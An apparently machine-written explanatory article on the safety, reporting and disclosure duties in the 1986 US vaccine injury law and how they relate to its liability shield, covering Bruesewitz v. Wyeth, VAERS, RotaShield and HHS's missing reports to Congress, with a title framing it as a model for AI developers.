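# The safety duties enacted with the vaccine liability shield of 1986, and their use as a model for AI developers

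## The liability shield and the duties enacted with it

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a United States federal law, limits when people can sue over injuries from vaccines. Most accounts of the Act concentrate on this liability shield and on the no-fault programme that pays injured people from a tax on vaccines. Congress also wrote safety duties into the same law. Clinics must record each vaccination and give families written information. Clinics and vaccine makers must report certain adverse events, meaning health problems that follow vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) must promote safer vaccines. The Act is a precedent for offering AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for monitoring and disclosure if Congress really made that trade in 1986, which depends on the wording of a few sections.

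### Why Congress acted

By the 1970s vaccination had made childhood diseases so rare that many parents feared the vaccines more than the diseases. Justice Antonin Scalia recounted the consequences in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision on the Act. Most of the alarm concerned DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which then contained whole killed pertussis bacteria. Parents blamed it for disabilities and developmental delays. DTP makers faced nine product-liability suits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic makers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

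Justice Stephen Breyer, in a separate opinion in the same case, drew on the House committee report behind the Act. Makers had told Congress that they could hardly get liability insurance and were thinking of leaving the market too. Many childhood vaccines had only one or two makers, so losing one could leave children unprotected against once-common killers such as whooping cough, which killed more than 4,000 Americans a year before routine vaccination. For families, winning compensation in court for a genuine vaccine injury was slow, costly and uncertain. The Act was meant to solve both problems.

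### How the shield works

Section 300aa–11 of the U.S. Code, *Petitions for compensation*, requires anyone seeking more than $1,000 for a vaccine injury from the vaccine's maker, or from whoever administered it, to petition the compensation programme before suing. Special masters at the Court of Federal Claims decide these petitions without considering fault, and an excise tax on each dose funds the awards. The rule covers vaccines on the Vaccine Injury Table, an official list of vaccines and associated injuries. The table now includes sixteen types of vaccine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026).

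Filing a petition delays a lawsuit but does not rule it out. Section 300aa–21 of the U.S. Code, *Authority to bring actions*, lets a claimant reject the programme's judgment and sue, or withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. Claimants increasingly choose to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service describes one attorney who filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could sue Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus. In 2025 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held that people who file their petitions too late cannot then sue the maker.

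Once a case reaches an ordinary court, state law governs it except where Congress has limited state law. The biggest limit is in § 300aa–22 of the U.S. Code, *Standards of responsibility*. A maker is not liable for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings. Courts presume that the warnings were proper if the maker shows that it complied, in all material respects, with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and with section 262, the provision under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses vaccines. A plaintiff can defeat the presumption by showing that the maker defrauded regulators during approval, or that it intentionally and wrongfully withheld safety information then or later. A plaintiff can also defeat it with clear and convincing evidence that the maker failed to take due care even though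 it followed the rules.

The same section bars suits based solely on a maker's failure to warn the patient or parent directly, so a maker can address its warnings to doctors.

Section 300aa–23 of the U.S. Code splits a trial into three stages, covering liability, ordinary damages, and then punitive damages. A vaccine maker owes no punitive damages if it complied with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act "and this chapter", unless it engaged in fraud, wrongful withholding of information, or other illegal activity that bore on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness and was related to the injury in the case.

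Sections 300aa–22 and 300aa–23 protect only vaccine makers. The shield for clinics and doctors is the rule that claims must go to the compensation programme first.

### The duties

Congress placed the safety duties in a separate part of the Act. Section 300aa–25 of the U.S. Code, *Recording and reporting of information*, covers vaccination records and adverse events. Section 300aa–26 covers information for families, and the sections on safer vaccines and on makers' records follow it. The table below gives only the penalties in those sections. Other laws apply separately, such as the one that lets the FDA revoke a licence.

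| Section | Who owes the duty | Trigger and duty | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300aa–25(a) | Health care provider | On giving a Table vaccine: record the date, the maker, the lot number and the provider's details | None |
| 300aa–25(b) | Health care provider and maker | On a Table event within seven days (or a longer period the Table sets), a contraindicating reaction named in the package insert, or another matter the Secretary specifies by regulation: report to the Secretary | None |
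| 300aa–26(a)–(c) | The Secretary | Within a year of 22 December 1987: produce and publish information on each vaccine's benefits and risks and on the compensation programme | None |
| 300aa–26(d) | Health care provider | Before giving a Table vaccine: hand over a copy of that information | None |
| 300aa–27 | The Secretary | Continuing duty: promote vaccines with fewer and less serious adverse reactions, and reduce risks through licensing, testing, surveillance and recalls; report to Congress within two years, then periodically | None |
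| 300aa–28(a)(1) | Maker | For each batch of a Table vaccine, or of any vaccine a state mandates: keep production and testing records, including significant problems | For intentionally destroying, altering, falsifying or concealing a record: a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per occurrence, or a $50,000 fine, up to a year in prison, or both |
| 300aa–28(a)(2)–(3) | Maker | When a safety test on a batch points to a potential imminent or substantial public health hazard: report within 24 hours, with a signed certification | The same, for tampering with or concealing the report |
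| 300aa–28(a)(4) | Maker | For each batch: keep distribution records and supply them on request | None |

The last column is mostly empty because most of the duties carry no penalty. The penalties Congress did attach cover deliberate tampering and concealment, but not a maker's careless record-keeping. These sections also set no penalty for a clinic that never reports an adverse event. The citizen-suit provision lets any person sue to make the Secretary perform a duty, but it does not allow such suits against clinics or makers. None of the duties in the table requires makers to design safer vaccines, a job that belongs to the Secretary.

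### What the shield depends on

The 1986 act only partly conditions the liability shield on monitoring for harm and disclosing it to the public, although people often describe the shield as protection given in return for both. A failure to monitor or disclose removes the protection only in some cases, mostly those involving conduct by the maker that other laws already governed.

A vaccine's maker keeps all of its protections when others fail in their duties, because nothing in §§ 300aa–11, 300aa–22 or 300aa–23 makes those protections depend on how HHS or clinics perform. The maker would be protected even if a clinic gave a mother no information sheet and never reported the seizure her child had that night, and the Secretary had sent Congress no report on safer vaccines for years. The starkest example is the bar on direct-warning suits, which has no exception for a family whose clinic told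 them nothing. The mother could not sue the maker solely for failing to warn her. The clinic would also keep the benefit of the compensation-first rule, which does not depend on the clinic's record either.

The maker's own failures matter more, though unevenly:

- **Claims go to the programme first.** This holds whatever the maker did. The one relevant limit lies in the definition of a vaccine-related injury, which, under the U.S. Code, leaves out harm from a contaminant that someone intentionally added to the vaccine.
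- **No liability for unavoidable side effects.** The maker must have made the vaccine properly and supplied proper warnings. The presumption about warnings turns on FDA law, and § 300aa–22 does not mention the Act's own reporting and record-keeping duties. A careless failure to report under § 300aa–25 would therefore not defeat the presumption by itself, unless the same lapse also broke an FDA rule that related to the injury. Deliberately hiding safety data would defeat it. Even then the maker could still try to prove that its warnings were adequate.
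- **No liability for failing to warn the patient directly.** Congress attached no condition about the maker's conduct.
- **No punitive damages.** Here the Act's own duties do seem to count. "This chapter" means chapter 6A of title 42, and the U.S. Code's *Sec. 300aa-25. Recording and reporting of information* sits in that chapter, as does § 300aa–28. On a plain reading, a maker that broke its reporting or record-keeping duties in a way related to the plaintiff's injury could lose this protection.

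That last link is an interpretation of the text, not a court's holding. It has little practical effect, because a plaintiff must go through the compensation programme and then prove the maker liable before punitive damages are considered.

Other parts of the statute also suggest that Congress tied the shield to compensation and kept the safety duties separate. According to the notes to § 300aa–1 of the U.S. Code, *Establishment*, the safety duties took effect on 22 December 1987 and the shield on 1 October 1988, so the duties applied without the shield for nine months. The timing alone proves little, but the severability clause in the same notes is better evidence. If a court finds a provision of the compensation part or the lawsuit-limits part unconstitutional, both parts generally become invalid. Congress left the safety duties out of that clause, so their validity does not depend on that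 of the other two parts.

The bargain the U.S. Supreme Court identified in *Bruesewitz* was also about compensation. Scalia wrote of a "quid pro quo" in which makers fund the programme from their sales and in exchange avoid costly litigation. Congress had delayed the limits on lawsuits until it passed the tax that funds the programme, which it did in 1987. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, doubted that makers bear the cost, because the tax, ordinarily 75 cents a dose, is included in the price buyers pay, and the majority had no evidence that it reduced sales. Neither the majority nor the dissent described the safety duties as something makers accepted in exchange for the shield.

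Parts of the shield depend on the maker's compliance with FDA law and its honesty with regulators, and one part probably also depends on the maker's own reporting and records. The rest of the monitoring and disclosure system was enacted alongside the shield, and the shield stays in force even if that system fails. It is therefore too strong to say that the shield is "conditioned on monitoring and disclosure".

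### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

The duties still mattered legally in 2011, when the Court had to decide how far the shield reached. Hannah Bruesewitz had received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, at six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 in the following month. After the compensation programme rejected their petition, her parents sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, claiming that the vaccine was defectively designed. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff accepts that the maker produced the vaccine as intended but argues that it should have chosen a safer design.

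The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part, that the Act bars every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects. Scalia argued mainly from the Act's text, which mentions defects in manufacture and warnings but not in design, the third kind that product-liability law recognises. He added that if a plaintiff could get around the shield by pointing to a different design, no side effect would count as unavoidable.

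Scalia then turned to the rest of the Act. He reasoned that design-defect suits push makers towards better designs and compensate the injured, and that Congress had provided other ways to do both. The compensation programme paid the injured. As ways to improve designs, he listed the Secretary's mandate to promote safer vaccines, the National Vaccine Program that coordinates federal research and testing, the duty of makers and providers to report adverse events, safety monitoring with eight managed-care organisations, and the FDA's power to revoke a licence. He concluded that Congress had made a "sensible choice" to leave judgments about vaccine design to federal experts instead of juries.

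This is probably the best support for the idea that monitoring replaced lawsuits, but Scalia used the duties only as evidence of what Congress meant in 1986. He did not ask whether HHS had carried them out, and he called the question of whether federal agencies could spur enough innovation on their own "surely beside the point". If the Court had treated performance of the duties as a condition of the shield, it could not have dismissed that question.

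Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wrote that the same provisions require the Secretary to promote better vaccines, but that no federal law requires makers to improve their designs as science advances. The FDA judges the vaccines that makers submit and does not consider whether a better one was feasible. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares vaccines already on the market but cannot order a maker to change one. Lawsuits had enforced a duty to improve designs, and without them the Act offered "only carrots and no sticks". She would have had courts decide in each case whether a feasible alternative design could have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia answered that judges would have no idea how much extra cost or lost efficacy was too much.

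The two sides also disagreed about what the small number of vaccine makers implied. Breyer thought makers needed protection because losing even one could cause shortages. Sotomayor wanted to keep the threat of lawsuits, because a company with one competitor or none has little reason to improve a vaccine that already sells well. She gave no example of a maker neglecting a safer design, and the majority gave no example of the federal mandate producing one, so the opinions don't settle the practical dispute. But she was right that nobody had given makers a legal duty to improve their designs, and the majority did not say otherwise.

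After the ruling, families can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, but not on the ground that the maker could have sold a safer vaccine. They must rely instead on the Secretary's duty to promote safer vaccines.

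## Recording and reporting adverse events

The Secretary cannot promote safer vaccines without knowing what happens to people after vaccination, and much of that information starts in clinic records. When a nurse gives a one-year-old girl her first dose of MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, section 300aa-25 requires the clinic to record the date, the vaccine's maker and lot number, and the name, address and, where appropriate, title of whoever gave it. The clinic must keep these details in the girl's permanent medical record or in a permanent office log that her parents can ask to see. If something goes wrong, investigators can use the lot number to look for other children who had vaccine from the same batch.

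Ten days later the girl develops encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The CDC and FDA publish a table of reportable events, which lists certain conditions and time limits for each vaccine. For MMR the table includes encephalitis within 15 days, so the clinic must report it, whether or not anyone there thinks the vaccine caused it. If she had fallen ill on day 40, the time limit would have passed, but the clinic could still have sent a report. For rotavirus vaccine the table includes intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of intestine slides into another, within 21 days.

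The girl's parents may well take her to a hospital instead of the clinic. The U.S. Code defines a health care provider, for this purpose, as a licensed professional or institution "under whose authority" a Table vaccine is administered. That includes a hospital that gives vaccines, but apparently not a neurologist in private practice who never vaccinates anyone, even though a neurologist may be the first to recognise the illness. The duty therefore falls most clearly on the clinic, which may never hear about the illness.

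### Where the reports go

The Act required reports to the Secretary but left the agencies to design the system. In 1990 the CDC and FDA set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to receive the reports. *The Complicated Task of Monitoring Vaccine Safety* (Ellenberg and Chen, 1997) describes the two systems that VAERS replaced. The FDA's system took reports mainly from vaccine makers, while the CDC's took them from state health coordinators, about events at public clinics that used vaccine supplied by the CDC. VAERS takes reports from makers, private doctors, public clinics, patients and parents.

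FDA rules place separate duties on vaccine makers. A maker must report any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, meaning not covered by the vaccine's labelling, within 15 calendar days of learning of it. Other events go into periodic reports, due every three months for the first three years after licensing and then once a year. A maker must report an event even if it believes the vaccine did not cause it. The FDA can revoke the licence of a maker that fails to keep these records or send these reports, which is a heavier penalty than any the Act sets for clinics.

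Section 300aa-28 covers vaccine batches rather than patients. If a safety test indicates a hazard, the maker must report it within 24 hours. The report must give the complete test results, identify the batch and any earlier batches that went into it, and name the person responsible for the test. The penalties for deliberately tampering with or concealing these reports, or the batch's production records, apply to the employee who did it, the person who ordered it and the company.

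The batch records also help with reports from patients. Ellenberg and Chen report that FDA medical officers have reviewed VAERS reports lot by lot every week since 1993. Parents' groups had searched the public database and raised questions about lots with many reports. But the number of reports for a lot means little by itself, because a lot of 500,000 doses will usually attract more reports than a lot of 50,000, and people filling in the form sometimes miscopy the lot number, which creates "lots" that never existed. The maker's distribution records at least show how many doses of a lot went out.

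### How reports become evidence

VAERS is a passive surveillance system, which means it depends on people sending in reports, and staff do not look for cases. The CDC and FDA accept every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event. Ellenberg and Chen defend this as a deliberate choice, since a system meant to give early warning should miss as little as possible, even if many of the events reported are coincidental. In the mid-1990s, VAERS received about 10,000 reports a year. About 15% described a serious event, which regulators define as death, life-threatening illness, a new or longer hospital stay, or permanent disability. Most of the others described problems such as fever and sore arms within a day or two of vaccination, and the vaccine clearly caused many of those. It was much harder to tell whether the vaccine had caused the serious events, because most were illnesses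 that people also get without vaccination.

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) shows how hard it is to tell from reports whether a vaccine caused a death. In the 1990s SIDS killed slightly more than one in every thousand American babies, or over 4,000 a year. Nearly all babies had several vaccinations in their first months, so some were bound to die soon after one by chance. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received about 200 reports of deaths a year. Most were of infants, and most of the infant deaths had been diagnosed as SIDS. FDA and CDC staff calculated how many SIDS deaths would occur by chance within given numbers of days after vaccination, and VAERS had received far fewer reports than that. Ellenberg and Chen acknowledge that missing reports could explain the shortfall, so it doesn't rule out that vaccines caused some of the deaths.

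Better evidence came from a large case-control study by the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, which compared babies who had died of SIDS with babies who had not. It found no sign that DTP caused SIDS. The vaccinated babies had a lower risk, probably because babies who got their shots on schedule were healthier to begin with. Critics of the vaccines objected that if nearly every child is vaccinated, vaccination might be raising the "normal" rate of SIDS. Researchers assumed that a vaccine causing sudden deaths would do so within a few days, so they compared how recently the babies who died and other babies of the same age had been to the clinic. This method works well for sudden deaths but would be much weaker for a disease that takes years to appear.

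VAERS also has no count of the people who had a vaccine and stayed well, so analysts usually cannot turn its reports into a rate. They can ask whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one vaccine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the event after the vaccine in question, and *b* is the number of reports of all other events after that vaccine, while *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other vaccines.

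Suppose VAERS holds 1,000 reports about vaccine X, of which 20 describe a bowel obstruction, and 50,000 reports about other vaccines, of which 100 do. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. Analysts often treat a PRR of at least 2, with at least three cases and a statistical check against chance, as worth a closer look. A PRR of 10 does not mean that vaccine X makes an obstruction ten times as likely, because babies might get vaccine X at the age when obstructions are most common.

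If doctors report only a tenth of all events, the PRR stays the same as long as that fraction holds for every vaccine and every illness. But uneven changes in reporting can exaggerate a risk or hide it. If news coverage brings in 20 more obstruction reports about vaccine X, the PRR nearly doubles, to 19.6, although no more babies have fallen ill. If clinics instead send in 4,000 extra reports of sore arms after vaccine X, the original 20 obstructions make up only 0.4% of its reports and the PRR falls to 2.

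To find out whether a vaccine raises the risk of an illness, researchers also need records of people who did not fall ill. The CDC's main source is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration with managed-care organisations that began in 1990. In *Bruesewitz*, Scalia counted it among the substitutes for lawsuits. The organisations already hold vaccination and diagnosis records for millions of patients, so the system does not depend on anyone filing a report. Researchers can compare illness rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, or in the same child just after a dose and several months later. The Datalink covers only a few per cent of the population, so a very rare event may take a long time to show up in it.

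### RotaShield

RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, is probably the best example of the whole sequence working. Wyeth, the defendant in *Bruesewitz*, brought it to market in 1998. In earlier trials, there were five cases of intussusception among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The CDC published the reports, said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. The physician Jake Scott recounts this in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece for CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

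The 15 reported cases were not clearly more than chance would produce. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks after those doses add up to about 29,000 years of infant life. At the ordinary rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 15 cases would occur within a week of a dose by chance alone. The CDC did a similar calculation at the time but was still concerned, because most of the reported cases had started within a week of a dose and VAERS never receives every case. If the 15 reports represented 30 or 40 actual cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

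Follow-up studies confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception, a bowel obstruction. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) compared 429 infants who had had the obstruction with 1,763 who had not. The risk was about 22 times as high in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, and the study estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. *Population-Based Study of Rotavirus Vaccination and Intussusception* (Kramarz et al., 2001) used the records of more than 460,000 children at ten managed-care organisations. It estimated fewer extra cases, about one per 11,000 vaccinated infants, but a peak risk in the first week of about 30 times the normal level. Wyeth had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999, after early results from the investigations.

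The trials had missed the risk because it was so small. Ellenberg and Chen had pointed out two years earlier that ordinary trials cannot detect a harm that affects one in 10,000, though such a harm would affect 400 of the four million babies born in America each year.

The RotaShield case is stronger evidence for the value of VAERS than for the value of the legal duty to report. HHS added intussusception to the Vaccine Injury Table only after the vaccine was withdrawn, so the clinicians who sent in the first reports probably had no legal obligation to do so. The problem was also unusually easy to detect, because the vaccine was new, intussusception is a distinctive emergency that often needs surgery, and symptoms appeared within days.

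### How much goes unreported

*The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) estimated what share of known vaccine reactions was reported to the government by comparing the number of reports with the number of reactions that other studies predicted. VAERS received reports of roughly 70% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, about 4% of cases of low blood platelets after MMR, and less than 1% of rashes after MMR. Clinicians were much more likely to report a rare, severe illness with a well-known link to the vaccine than a rash.

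Even severe adverse events can go unreported. *The Reporting Sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for Anaphylaxis and for Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (Miller et al., 2020) compared VAERS with rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis and between 12% and 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Anaphylaxis is a life-threatening allergic reaction that usually starts within minutes, so doctors have good reason to connect it with the injection.

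People often quote a much lower figure, fewer than 1%, for the share of adverse events reported to VAERS. It appears in Lazarus and colleagues (2010), *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, the final report of a project that HHS funded at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a Massachusetts insurer. The figure may be about right for all events, including sore arms and coincidental illnesses, but the evidence from Miller and colleagues shows that it is wrong for anaphylaxis.

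The project deserves more attention than the 1% figure. The researchers wrote software that searched patients' electronic records for possible reactions in the 30 days after each vaccination and prepared a report for the doctor to approve. It found 35,570 possible reactions in 1.4 million doses, or about 2.6 for every 100 doses. The team then wanted to test the system with the CDC, but reported that its contacts there had left or stopped answering. This promising fix for the reporting problem stalled at least partly because the CDC, which receives the reports, did not follow up.

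Clinicians' own accounts also suggest that many events go unreported. In a survey by McNeil and colleagues (2013), *Who Is Unlikely to Report Adverse Events after Vaccinations to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)?*, about 37% of health care providers said they had seen at least one adverse event after vaccination. Only about 17% of those had ever reported one to VAERS. Some of the unreported events were surely minor and outside the legal duty, so the survey does not show how often providers broke the law, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate.

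Part of the reason is that the government does not check whether clinicians report. Ellenberg and Chen wrote that without enforcement, "or even any monitoring of reporting practices", nobody could assume anything about how fully clinicians complied. But knowingly filing a false VAERS report is a federal crime. A citizen suit would hardly help a parent who learned that a clinic had failed to report a seizure as required. The parent would have to give 60 days' notice and identify a duty that the Secretary had failed to perform, and § 300aa-25 does not require the Secretary to police clinics.

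### The changes of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 HHS tried a different approach, which relies partly on payment. Its stated aim was to improve how the federal government identifies, documents, investigates and responds to health problems after vaccination (HHS, 2026). CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* lists four parts: a clinic at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study and treat people with such problems, a proposal to pay doctors for filing VAERS reports, a requirement that electronic health records capture vaccine-related adverse events, and a CDC contract to update VAERS so that people can file from a phone. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the Secretary behind the package, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as a vaccine sceptic.

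Scott writes in his CIDRAP piece that anyone who has filled in the VAERS form in the middle of a clinic day understands why so many events go unreported, and he does not object to making the system easier to use. He does object to the payments and the clinic, which in his view collect claims that a vaccine caused an injury without verifying them, so recorded injuries would rise whether or not real ones did. He argues that reporting worked in the RotaShield case because researchers followed up the reports by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants, without anyone having to treat the 15 reports as confirmed injuries.

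How far the objection applies to the payments depends on what doctors must do to receive them. The proposal is probably the billing code that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had put forward in July. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) describes an extra payment for each 15 minutes a doctor spends diagnosing and treating vaccine adverse effects. The doctor would have to document that the problem followed vaccination and make a medically appropriate assessment to rule out other causes. The summary does not list a VAERS report among the conditions for payment.

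So there would be some checking, more than Scott's criticism suggests. But a doctor examining one patient can rarely do what the code requires. Ellenberg and Chen explained that, for most serious events, a single case almost never shows whether the vaccine was responsible. Even after a doctor rules out an infection or a drug reaction, the event may still be a coincidence. Scott is right that more bills or reports would not solve this problem.

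CMS finalized the payment on 4 November 2026, describing it as separate billing for the time needed to diagnose, treat and counsel patients with vaccine adverse effects. The new fee schedule generally takes effect on 1 January 2027. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the payment will cover very few visits by children, the patients Congress had in mind in 1986, unless other insurers adopt the code.

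According to Scott, the NIH clinic was open when HHS announced the package, but the electronic-records requirement and the VAERS update were still to come. The records requirement could be the most useful part, because electronic records also cover patients who had the same vaccine and stayed well. If HHS gives researchers access to those patients' records too, they can calculate rates and make the kind of comparison that settled the question about RotaShield. If HHS collects only suspected injuries, VAERS will have more reports but still no count of vaccinated patients from which to calculate rates.

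## The government's own duties: information statements and safer vaccines

### Vaccine Information Statements

Section 300aa-26 requires the Secretary to produce Vaccine Information Statements, the sheets families rely on before an injection. Each statement must describe the vaccine's benefits and risks in understandable terms and mention the compensation programme. The Secretary may add other relevant information. The CDC, which writes the statements, must allow 60 days for public comment and consult the FDA, health care providers, parents' organisations and the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a panel that advises the Secretary.

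In 1986 Congress required the pamphlets to include ten items, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Among them were the early warning signs of a serious reaction, the groups at higher risk, and a form on which parents could record what happened. The CDC did not finish the first pamphlets until October 1991, almost three years late, and they were too long for most parents to read in a waiting room. In 1993 Congress cut the ten items to four and dropped the requirement for a public hearing. The CDC then reduced the pamphlets to short sheets. The law no longer requires a statement to explain how to recognise or report a reaction, although the CDC still includes both.

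Clinics must give the statement before a vaccination and add pictures or a spoken explanation where appropriate. Since 1993 the duty has applied to adult patients as well as to children's parents. Not all clinics comply. In a national survey that Davis and colleagues published in 2001, 69% of paediatricians and 72% of family doctors said their offices gave parents the statements. The doctors were reporting on their own offices, so the true figures may well have been lower.

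Section 300aa-26 sets no penalty for clinics that fail to hand out the information statements, so the strongest outside pressure probably comes from the federal Vaccines for Children programme, which supplies free vaccine only to clinics that agree to distribute them.

In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network (ICAN), a nonprofit that campaigns against federal vaccine policy, asked HHS to add ingredient lists, fuller descriptions of clinical trials and the adverse events makers report after licensing to the information statements. The Defender's *HHS Reinstated Vaccine Safety Task Force After CHD Sued the Agency* describes the request. Some parents would want that information, but adding all of it would bring back the long pamphlets Congress abandoned in 1993.

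### The safer-vaccines mandate

Section 300aa-27, the safer-vaccines mandate, matters more to the case for the liability shield because Scalia counted it among the substitutes for lawsuits over vaccine design. Under the section's general duty, the Secretary must promote childhood vaccines that are safer than those on the market on 22 December 1987. The duty also covers labelling, storage and research.

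In December 1989 Congress added a task force to recommend how to carry out this duty. The NIH director chairs it, and the heads of the FDA and the CDC are the other members. The Secretary must also report to one House committee and one Senate committee on what HHS has done. The first report was due by 22 December 1989, with others "periodically thereafter".

The general duty to promote safer vaccines would be hard to enforce in court. Congress set no target or budget, so a Secretary who paid for a little vaccine research could claim to have met it. The lawsuits have concentrated on the task force and the reports to Congress, probably because it is much easier to check whether a task force exists or a report was sent. Even the reporting duty is less exact than campaigners suggest when they call the reports "biennial", because the law fixes a date only for the first. Theirs is still the natural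 reading, since each report must cover the preceding two years.

### What the first task force did

HHS set up the task force in 1990, according to a 2018 letter from the department that Nevada attorney Ray Flores cited in *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). In its final report, published in January 1998, the Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines (1998) thanked staff from the three agencies and other parts of HHS for discussions over the previous four years, so much of the work seems to have started well after 1990.

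The members began with the problem that had led to the Act, that people worry more about a vaccine's side effects once the disease is rare. In 1996 VAERS received almost twice as many reports as there were reported cases of the diseases that vaccines prevent. The task force made four groups of recommendations:

- **Education.** Find out what parents and health professionals know and fear about vaccines, then develop better ways to explain the benefits and risks.
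- **Research and development.** When evidence links a vaccine to an adverse event, study the biology, look for tests that identify people at risk, and use improved vaccines wherever possible. The government should also support vaccines that only small groups need.
- **Surveillance.** Follow large populations, including adults, to detect rare harms, and study what happens when people receive several vaccines together. Agencies should share data with other countries and review what makers do with the reports they receive.
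- **Coordination.** Give continuing responsibility for vaccine safety to an Interagency Vaccine Group, with regular advice from outside experts. It would review licensed vaccines and the recommended schedule, and follow up reports of serious or frequent adverse events.

The task force put the cost of developing a new vaccine at roughly $200 million. Once an effective and safe product was on sale, it wrote, the level of real or perceived harm had to be "high indeed" to justify that expense. Sotomayor made much the same point in *Bruesewitz* thirteen years later. To encourage safer vaccines, the task force recommended more public funding and closer work with industry. Its summary set no deadlines or budgets, and its advice did not oblige any maker to replace a vaccine.

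HHS disbanded the task force later in 1998, probably because of the proposal to hand its work to an interagency group. A permanent group might have done the job better, but § 300aa-27 makes the task force responsible for recommendations and has no provision for transferring that responsibility. The section also doesn't specify how long the task force must last, so it is unclear whether HHS broke the law by closing it.

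### The missing reports to Congress

ICAN began asking for the documents in August 2017, after its founder, Del Bigtree, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a lawyer in private practice, met NIH officials to discuss vaccine safety. It sent two requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued over both in 2018. People often confuse the two cases, which concerned different documents.

The first suit sought the task force's recommendations since January 2009. According to ICAN's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018), NIH found 37 pages and passed them to another HHS agency, which first withheld them by mistake. After ICAN appealed, the agency released 30 pages, which contained recommendations from a different body, the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines. The agency also sent a link to the task force's 1998 report, which ICAN rejected because it fell outside the dates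 of the request. ICAN's own filing therefore shows that the task force did produce a report.

In the second suit, *ICAN v. HHS*, ICAN sought the Secretary's reports to Congress, with Kennedy as one of its lawyers. The suit ended in July 2018 with an agreed order, and the court did not rule on any contested facts. According to Flores's later complaint, HHS admitted that it "could not locate copies" of the reports.

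In its press release *US District Court Judge signs order granting Plaintiff, Informed Consent Action Network* (2018), ICAN made the stronger claim that HHS had admitted it "never, not even once, submitted a single biennial report". In another release, ICAN went further and said the reports "were never created". Flores made a similar leap in his complaint. He wrote that HHS could not find the reports, and in the next paragraph he wrote that an earlier Secretary had conceded that nobody ever sent any.

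A search in 2018 could have missed a report from 1989, especially if HHS had kept it only on paper. ICAN's request also covered only HHS's records, not the archives of the two committees that should have received the reports. The stronger claim, that there were never any reports, may still be true. HHS had good reason to hand over a report if it had one, and losing a single document is much more plausible than losing a whole series covering nearly thirty years. When HHS revived the task force in 2025, it promised its "first formal report to Congress", which fits the stronger claim, though the phrase could mean the first from the revived body.

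HHS could not show that it had performed this duty, and probably neglected it for decades. The 1998 report did not satisfy the duty, because it contained recommendations to the Secretary, and the law requires the Secretary to tell Congress what HHS did.

### Whether vaccines became safer

At least two childhood vaccines became safer after 1987, so Bigtree was wrong to infer that if HHS could not write a report every two years, there was "little hope" that it was doing the harder work of improving vaccines.

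The whooping cough vaccine had caused most of the lawsuits behind the Act. Acellular pertussis vaccines contain a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole killed bacteria. The FDA licensed the first one in 1991 for the fourth and fifth doses, and approved one for infants in 1996. Rosenthal, Chen and Hadler compared reports to VAERS in 1996 and counted 9.8 reports per 100,000 doses of the old combined vaccine and 2.9 per 100,000 of the new one. For seizures, the figures were 1.7 and 0.5. VAERS cannot give true rates, but clinical trials also found less fever and less prolonged crying after the acellular vaccines.

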